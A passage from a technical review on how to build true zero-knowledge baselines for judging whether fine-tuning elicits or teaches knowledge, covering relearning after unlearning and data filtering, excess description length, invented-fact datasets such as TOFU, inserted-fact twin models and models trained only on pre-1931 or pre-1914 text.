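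The DETER model's poor starting point can't fully explain its slow relearning. Before fine-tuning, its loss on PubMed papers was about 8 above the unfiltered model's. An RMU model in the same experiment started about 4 above, yet needed only 0.15 million tokens to relearn. Timing seems to matter more. When Glarou and Jaggi applied the reversed training to a finished 521-million-parameter model, the training needed to relearn rose by only about 5%, but it rose more than 13-fold when they applied it throughout pretraining. Perhaps the rest of the network develops around the suppression when it starts early. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the DETER models have less medical knowledge left or organise it differently.

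The RMU result in this experiment is the opposite of the earlier ones because the starting model was different. Shilov and colleagues applied RMU to a model that knew biology, and it recovered more than six times faster than the filtered models. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that had already gone through filtering, and relearning took about 50% more training than with filtering alone. RMU had little knowledge to hide in that model, so it only added some scrambling, which took about one extra training step to undo.

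Fast relearning is reasonable evidence that a model knew the subject, but slow relearning is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because the model's training can slow relearning for other reasons.

### Criteria that seem to need no baseline

Several researchers have proposed more formal ways to separate elicitation from teaching. The definitions of the three below don't require a filtered model, but each method depends on some comparison, and in practice that comparison tends to involve a filtered model or something like it.

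The first is the excess description length (EDL) of Donoway and colleagues, described at the start. Its formula can also be written as

EDL = Σ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)]

On a plot of loss against examples, this measure is the area between the learning curve and its final level. It uses the whole curve, whereas the relearning cost uses only the point where the curve crosses a threshold. It also doesn't need an unfiltered model, which the relearning cost uses to set that threshold. The experimenter can calculate the area from the training log and the final model's loss on held-out data.

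Donoway and colleagues work through several toy cases. In one, the labels are random. With four equally likely answers, each label takes 2 bits to encode at the start of training, and labels on new examples still take 2 bits at the end, so the EDL is zero on average however long training lasts. In another, a subject consists of many separate concepts, and each example covers one of them at random. With 100 concepts, it takes about 519 examples on average for every concept to appear. If we assume for simplicity that an answer takes 2 bits to encode the first time its concept appears and none after that, learning all 100 concepts gives an EDL of 200 bits.

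A model that already knows the subject may be unsure only about what kind of answer the experimenter wants. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct replies. One sample answer is enough to show the model which kind is wanted, and this takes perhaps 2 bits.

The gap between 2 bits and 200 is easy to interpret because, in the toy case, we know the EDL of a model that starts with no knowledge. With a real subject nobody knows that number, and an experimenter would probably estimate it with a filtered model. If leaked text and neighbouring subjects had already taught that model 40 of the 100 concepts, its EDL would be 120. Against that baseline, a model that started with no knowledge would seem unusually slow to learn, and one that already knew half the subject, with an EDL of 100, would seem to know almost none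 of it.

Donoway and colleagues also warn that a model often learns the format of its answers before their content, so the early part of the curve can drop steeply even for a model with no knowledge of the subject. They recommend scoring only the tokens that make up the answer. A similar effect may explain why Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models caught up on medical papers within three steps. The EDL also depends on the training procedure, including the learning rate, so a comparison is fair only if the procedure stays fixed.

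Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose telling the two apart by what the model could do before fine-tuning. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice with a limited budget for sampling and search. They call training elicitation if it makes some of these behaviours more likely, and creation, which is close to teaching, if it adds new behaviours to the set.

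They use a standard result about training with a reward and a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best response distribution is

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where p₀ is the original probability of response y, R is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives the right answer once in 1,000 tries and a particular wrong answer every second try. The right answer becomes the more common one as soon as its reward exceeds the other's by β · ln 500, or about 6.2β. A score can therefore jump from almost nothing to almost perfect without the model gaining any new behaviour.

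This criterion compares a model with itself before training, so no one has to pretrain a second model. But it needs a way to distinguish a rare ability from a lucky guess. On a four-option exam, a model that picks letters at random will choose the right one at least once in ten tries about 94% of the time, which would put nearly every correct answer within its accessible support. An experimenter can ask for written answers instead, or check whether the model answers correctly more often than an ignorant model would. The second option requires the filtered baseline again, and if leaked text has raised that baseline's rate of correct answers, real traces of knowledge will look like luck. Li and Liu argue a position without reporting experiments, and they acknowledge that accessible support has no single correct estimator.

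The third approach compares facts within one model. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 800 medical terms and their catalogue codes, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model for each code 50 times with random sampling. They counted a fact as latent knowledge if at least one of the 50 answers was correct.

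The model learned the latent facts after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data and the others after 11.4. After 20 passes it had learned 98.4% of the latent facts and 69.7% of the rest. It learned latent facts faster if it had got them right more often. Those it had got right in at least 10% of the samples took 1.0 pass on average, and those it had got right less often took 3.4. The model also tended to learn facts faster when the term's code and disease annotations appeared more often in medical sources, but latent knowledge remained the strongest predictor after allowing for that.

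This design has two advantages. Both groups of facts belong to the same model, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. Lucky guesses are also rare, since a model guessing at random among the catalogue's roughly 19,000 codes would hit the right one in 50 tries only about 0.3% of the time. But the comparison group isn't a true zero-knowledge baseline either. If the model would give the right code in 1% of samples, there is a 61% chance that 50 samples will contain no correct answer. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi would then count the fact as unknown, and such facts make the model learn the "unknown" group faster than it would learn truly unknown facts, just as leaked text speeds up learning in a filtered model.

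### How each error changes the verdict

An example with invented numbers shows in which direction a flawed baseline skews the results. An experimenter concludes that a model has hidden knowledge if it needs fewer than half as many tokens as the baseline to learn the subject. A model with no knowledge of the subject would need 100 million tokens. Model A has hidden knowledge and needs 40 million. Model B never learned the subject, but it learns quickly and needs 70 million.

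| Baseline | Its cost | Cut-off | Model A (40 million) | Model B (70 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True zero | 100 million | 50 million | Knowing | Not knowing |
| Has leakage and transfer | 60 million | 30 million | Not knowing (wrong) | Not knowing |
| Generally weak | 150 million | 75 million | Knowing | Knowing (wrong) |
| Both | 90 million | 45 million | Knowing | Not knowing |

Leakage and transfer give the baseline a head start, so it needs less training to learn the subject. This lowers the cut-off, and the test no longer detects model A's real knowledge. If filtering has made the baseline worse at reading or slower to learn, it needs more training, and model B looks knowledgeable only because the baseline is slow. In the last row, the verdicts are right only because the two errors happen to nearly cancel. A better filter alone would make those verdicts worse, since it would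 remove the head start and leave the weakness.

If C₀ is the cost from true zero, h is the share of it that leakage and transfer save, and w is the factor by which general weakness slows learning, the baseline's cost is

C(F) = C₀ · (1 − h) · w

An experimenter who thinks the cut-off is at half of C₀ has actually set it at 0.5 · (1 − h) · w. In the last row, h is 0.4 and w is 1.5, so the cut-off is at 0.45.

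Learning the format also affects the test. Suppose every model needs an extra 20 million tokens to get used to the style of the text. Model A now needs 60 million and the true-zero baseline 120 million, so Model A needs exactly half as many as the baseline and no longer passes. Adding the same number of tokens to every model's total moves the ratio towards 1, which hides knowledge. The effect is even stronger if the test prompt supplies the missing material, since both models may then reach the target performance with hardly any fine-tuning.

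In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the RMU model needed about 67% as much further training as the document-filtered model, 33% as much as the loss-masked model and 8% as much as the token-removal model. Under the "under half" rule, it counts as having hidden knowledge when compared with the two token-filtered models, but not when compared with the document-filtered one, whose training data still included a fair amount of medical text. The 8% figure may overstate the RMU model's hidden knowledge, since the token-removal model also had to learn to produce medical words it had never practised. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the RMU model needed 15% as much further training as one filtered model and 14% as much as the other, so the choice of baseline made no difference.

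It is therefore sensible to test against at least two baselines, one with a narrow filter and one with a wide filter. If the two give different verdicts, the experimenter should report the disagreement instead of picking one. Someone checking a model for dangerous knowledge should worry most about a "not knowing" verdict based on a leaky baseline, because that error could let a risky model through.

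Shilov and colleagues used the checkpoint matching described earlier to check for general weakness. Their selective gradient masking model was slightly worse at ordinary text than the filtered models, which might have explained why it relearned biology slowly. They repeated the fine-tuning from earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, saved when their loss on general knowledge matched the masked model's. The masked model still took about as long to relearn biology as the model with the narrow filter, so general weakness alone doesn't explain its slow relearning.

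### Two students with the same weak labels

The errors have the same effects on the weak-to-strong comparison proposed at the start, which trains a filtered and an unfiltered student on the same imperfect labels and measures prior knowledge as the difference between their scores.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the supervisor scores 60% and the unfiltered student reaches 70%. A student that knew nothing beforehand would reach 62% from the labels alone, so prior knowledge adds 8 points. If the filtered student has some leaked or transferred knowledge, the labels will bring that out too. It might reach 66%, and the experimenter would credit prior knowledge with only 4 points and conclude that weak labels mostly teach new knowledge rather than elicit what the student already has. If the filtered student has no such knowledge and also reads poorly, it might reach only 59%. The estimate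 would then be 11 points, and weak supervision would look better at eliciting knowledge than it is. The second error is more dangerous for people who hope to supervise very capable models this way.

Comparing the students by performance gap recovered could hide the difference entirely, because each student has its own ceiling, the score it reaches with correct labels. If the unfiltered student's ceiling is 80%, it recovers (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or half the gap. A student that knew nothing might reach only 64% even with correct labels, and it would also recover half, (62 − 60) / (64 − 60). It is better to compare the raw scores, or to use the unfiltered student's ceiling for both. With the shared ceiling, the second student recovers only a tenth of the gap.

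The experimenter could also have the supervisor answer the held-out questions and count how often each student repeats the supervisor's wrong answers. A student that knows the subject has some basis for departing from a wrong label, while an ignorant one can do little except copy the pattern. If the filtered student repeats many more of the mistakes, the other student's prior knowledge is a plausible reason. A leaky baseline would shrink this difference as well, but a slow learner might repeat fewer of the mistakes, so the two errors would be harder to confuse.

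The main filtering studies (O'Brien and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, Shilov and colleagues, Maiwald and colleagues, and Glarou and Jaggi) do not report this experiment. They fine-tuned their models on genuine target text, not on a weaker model's labels. It is uncertain whether anyone else has run it.

The experiment wouldn't require new pretraining, because O'Brien and colleagues have released both kinds of model, but the effect would be hard to measure. Their unfiltered model scores only about 9 points above the filtered ones on the 868 WMDP-Bio questions that remain after the guessable ones are removed. With half of those questions set aside for training, 434 are left for the test, and the difference between two students would have a standard error of about 3 points, too large to measure an effect of 4 or 8 points with any confidence. Medicine would be easier, because the version of the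 MedMCQA exam that Glarou and Jaggi use has 4,183 questions, enough to reduce the standard error to about 1 point.

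## Baselines built from invented facts or date cut-offs

Most of these errors arise because experimenters can't be sure what a filtered model has learned about the target domain. They can get around this by inventing a subject, so that no existing text could have taught it, or by choosing facts from after the model's training data ends. Neither method needs a filter that can recognise a real subject, but each can fail in its own ways.

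### Authors who don't exist

To test unlearning methods, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, invented 200 authors. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each one, based on attributes they supplied, such as a birthplace, a birth year and a genre. They then fine-tuned one copy of a model on all 200 authors and another copy, the "retain model", on all but 2, 10 or 20 of them. If unlearning works, the first copy should behave like the retain model after it unlearns the authors the retain model never saw.

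The retain model was trained on at least 180 other authors, so it has learned the format and style of the answers about as well as the fully trained copy. The difference between the two should therefore come almost entirely from facts about the authors left out of its training, rather than from format learning.

Models that had never seen any of the authors still got well above zero. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on the questions and Phi-1.5 scored 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on the authors raised these scores to 0.98 and 0.87. The measure, called ROUGE-L recall, explains much of the high starting point:

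score = (most words the two answers share in the same order) / (words in the correct answer)

One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in. The correct answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model that gives the same sentence with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction" gets the genre wrong but matches 8 of the 10 words, for a score of 0.8. The researchers told GPT-4 to write self-contained answers and to put the author's full name in the question, so a model can get many words right by repeating the question.

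A language model could also guess details about invented people it had never read about, if it shared the stereotypes of the model that invented them. In a trial with 50 invented authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980, very often 1975, and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". Maini and colleagues reduced the problem by setting the attributes themselves and taking words for the titles from a list of real books. But they still had GPT-4 base each name on the author's birthplace, gender and birth year, so the name remains a clue to all three.

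Their other main measure largely removes the effect of wording. It divides the average probability of five wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct one, after adjusting for length. The wrong answers use the same sentence with a different fact. Even a model that knows nothing about the author won't always give a ratio of 1, because some genres are more common than others. The researchers therefore compare the distribution of ratios with the retain model's instead of assuming what ratio an ignorant model would give.

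The dataset of invented authors' biographies has also been public since January 2024, so a model pretrained on later web text may have seen it, and a new experiment would need new invented authors.

### Inserting facts into one of two twins

TOFU adds its facts in fine-tuning, but models learn most of what they know in pretraining. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier experiments that pretrained models on fictional biographies or added synthetic facts partway through pretraining. Its own method returns to a saved checkpoint, edits some of the documents that come next and repeats that stretch of training. The paper used this method to study real facts, but it could also produce a pair of models that differ only in a few invented facts, without requiring two full pretraining runs.

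Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted facts over a whole pretraining run. They had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase each of four texts about fictional but realistic entities 10,000 times. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answers to questions about these entities, then raised or lowered the number of paraphrases in the next stretch of data to keep that probability on a planned path. The twin was an existing model, OLMo-2-1B, with the same starting weights and, apart from the experimental changes, the same training batches.

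The program inserted 26 million tokens, about 0.012% of the training data. At the end, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 25% of factual questions about the entities correctly. Its twin can serve as a nearly clean example of a model that was never shown the facts, but it is much less certain that the exposed model knows them. An experimenter who assumes it knows every inserted fact would wrongly fault the test for not detecting knowledge the model doesn't have.

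In the same training run, Bordt and Pawelczyk tested a skill by inserting 500,000 made-up arithmetic problems about things like the number of owls in an otter pool. The model and its twin then solved new problems after seeing three worked examples.

| Steps in the solution | Trained on such problems | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 39.2% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 16.4% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 51.5% | 5.8% |
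| 10 | 9.1% | 4.8% |

Answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22, so random guessing gets 4.3% right. The twin was never trained on these problems, but it was trained on plenty of ordinary arithmetic, and the worked examples showed what to do. Its accuracy was far from zero on the easiest problems and fell to near chance only on the longer ones.

### Many experiments in one run

These were two of ten experiments that Bordt and Pawelczyk ran together. The changes hardly affected the model otherwise: it scored 55.15% on 10,000 held-out benchmark questions, and its twin scored 55.51%. This is a much closer match than most filtered models provide, partly because the two models share a random seed.

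Sharing a run also lets experimenters give different facts different amounts of exposure. In another of the ten experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk put the answers to real benchmark questions into the training data. They inserted some questions 4 times and others up to 144 times, and held back 10,000. Accuracy was about 1 point higher than on the held-back questions after 4 repetitions, and 19 points higher after 144. If the facts were invented, the held-back ones could serve as the never-shown baseline within the same model, which would rule out differences in general ability between models.

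This only works if the experiments don't affect each other. Formally, for every experiment *i* and every set *T* of the others, the outcome *Y* should have the same distribution with or without them:

Yᵢ(i alone) = Yᵢ(i together with T)

Testing every combination would require a huge number of pretraining runs, so Bordt and Pawelczyk use the short check described earlier. They train an existing model a little further on each experiment's data, which makes up about 1% of the total, and measure the outcomes of all the experiments each time.

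Bordt and Pawelczyk tested whether the check can detect interference by trying it on benchmarks that were likely to overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. The ten experiments showed no significant effects on each other. This is reassuring, but a short test may miss effects that build up over a full run. The method also didn't suit the experiment on deleted passages. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour, so putting a hundred invented viruses in one training run would probably need more care than combining one invented virus with some arithmetic.

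### Models trained only on old text

A date cut-off allows the use of real subjects, because any fact that arose after a model's training data ends should be new to it. Several teams have set the cut-off far in the past. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model whose training data ends in 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes smaller models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918.

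All three developers report that later text got into the training data. The date in a library catalogue often isn't the date of the text itself, and for a journal or other serial it may be the year of the first issue. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM could date the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, and traced this to a likely source, a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that started in 1789.

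Kocur checked 3,978 documents that came from outside the Polish digital libraries. Thirteen were scans from collections that hold modern editions, and the date field had flagged none of them. A search for modern words helped more. "Hitler" appeared in 331 documents before the clean-up and in none afterwards. But such a search has to leave out words that already existed, such as "Stalin", which was a surname in the Polish press of 1914.

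Old works also come with newer text. Levine and colleagues mention later introductions and footnotes, and Kocur found later translations, including 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish version from the late 1930s. A library had filed these works by literary period rather than by date of translation. Kocur estimates that later text from this source still makes up 0.04% to 0.38% of the corpus, or very roughly 3 to 26 million tokens. Levine and colleagues also found that modern AI systems for transcribing scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts that aren't on the page.

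### Leakage after pretraining

A model that only continues text is hard to question, so developers usually fine-tune it on example instructions and answers, which tend to be modern. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Later they used one version of Claude to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They concede that this shapes talkie's behaviour in anachronistic ways. After such training, an earlier version answered in numbered lists like those on modern websites.

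Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting an answer only if all its words came from a passage written before 1914 or from a short list of function words such as "the". A modern model still wrote the questions for the smaller of their two training sets, and people checked the questions for later knowledge.

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) takes a lighter approach for more recent cut-offs, using a small language model to keep only "timeless" fine-tuning examples. Its instructions define text as time-sensitive only if it states facts that could become outdated. One example of text to keep describes the features of React 18, a programming tool released in 2022. That description won't become outdated, but it would still leak later knowledge into a model that is supposed to know nothing after 2015.

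### How developers test for later knowledge

One test measures how surprising a model finds descriptions of historical events:

surprise = −log₂ p(description and year) / length in bytes

Luo and colleagues tested models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines, dated from 1700 to 2025. For the historical models, surprise rose around the cut-off and stayed higher afterwards. For a modern Llama model it stayed fairly flat, so the later events aren't simply harder to predict. Kocur ran a similar test on vocabulary. In the largest Polish model, surprise was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for words from after 1918 than for words from the period. Two modern Polish models didn't show this gap.

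Averages like these can't rule out a few leaked facts, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year of each. The lower figure in the table is for answers with the right year and some correct detail that wasn't in the question, and the higher figure is for answers with such a detail, whether or not the year was right.

| Model | Cut-off | Events before the cut-off | Events after it |
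|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0–0.5% | 0.0% |

The low scores in the last column are weak evidence that little leaked, because the models also remember little of what they were supposed to learn. TimeCapsuleLLM's zero is almost no evidence about leakage, since the model could hardly answer any question. TypewriterLM recalled at most a fifth of the earlier events. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate, its 0.6% would mean that about 3% of the later events had leaked. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an event the corpus covers properly.

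*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) reports a cleaner result for models with recent cut-offs, which correctly completed 67 of 83 prompts about US presidents from before their cut-offs and none about later presidents or major events. This is good evidence against widespread leakage, but a short list of famous facts can easily miss a leak about something obscure.

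### Prediction or leakage

A model can answer a question about the future correctly without a leak. Kocur found a loan from 1908 with repayments running to 1968, and a comic story from 1905 set in 1953. A model trained on such texts can legitimately connect those years with certain events. It can also predict when elections are due and extend trends in population or technology.

The earlier version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. A well-informed person in 1930 might have guessed that, because he was already governor of New York. But the model also named the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act, and nobody could have predicted those titles. It gave the wrong year for both, so a test that required exact dates would have missed the leak. Questions about arbitrary details, marked leniently on dates, are probably the best way to detect such partial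 knowledge.

On nearly 5,000 event descriptions from *The New York Times*, talkie's surprise rose most for the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. It may have risen less for earlier years because the 1930s still resembled the world in the training data, or because text about those years had leaked into that data. The surprise curve can't separate the two explanations, and Levine and colleagues found that the model knew some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. On other matters the model plainly extrapolates. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it considers a second world war unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

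A model can score above zero even on a subject that didn't exist at its training cut-off. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text some example Python functions and 100 attempts at each of a set of programming problems. The models solved a few, and every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting letters forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The prompt supplied the programming language, and the model needed only some idea of what it means to reverse an operation.

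### Which baseline suits which question

| Condition for a true zero | Filtered subject | Invented facts | Date cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target knowledge in the weights | Leakage and transfer | Nearly met for arbitrary facts, but not for skills | Leakage, transfer and predictable trends |
| Nothing supplied by the test | Depends on the prompt | Names and wording give clues | Questions may describe the event |
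| Twin otherwise identical | Roughly | Very nearly | Poor for historical models, better for cut-offs a year apart |
| Known score floor | Hard to measure | The twin's score | Clear only for unpredictable details |

The historical models do worst on the third condition. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better than talkie on average, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap. Poor transcription may explain some of the rest. Their models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts as from human transcriptions, or about 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning of the machine text.

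The style of English in a test also affects scores. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday scenes from HellaSwag in older English, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of GPT-2 XL, a model trained on web text, fell from 48.2% to 41.2%. A historical model may therefore fail a modern virology exam partly because it is unfamiliar with modern English, as well as with virology. This would be much less of a problem with two models whose cut-offs are a year apart.

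Invented facts are best for checking the test itself. Experimenters can insert a fact a known number of times, confirm that the model learned it, suppress it, and see whether the relearning test still detects it. But knowing one invented author's birthplace doesn't help a model learn another's, whereas understanding how one virus replicates makes it easier to learn about another virus. The amount of text it takes to learn 20 invented biographies is therefore a poor guide to how much it takes to learn virology. An invented subject with connected facts would be more realistic, but experimenters would have to borrow from real subjects, and the model's knowledge of those would transfer, as it did with the arithmetic problems.

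Date cut-offs suit questions about whether a model can work out something new, such as a forecast or a later discovery. They also suit narrow subjects with a clear beginning, like a virus that nobody had described before a certain year. They can't produce a model that is ignorant of virology as a whole but otherwise up to date. Filtering is the only practical choice of the three methods for that.

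Invented facts could make filtering easier to check. Before filtering, a team could write web pages about several made-up viruses, in styles its filter tends to miss, and add them to the corpus. It would keep a few other made-up viruses out of the corpus. If the finished model knew arbitrary details about the first group but not the second, the filter must have missed some of the added pages.
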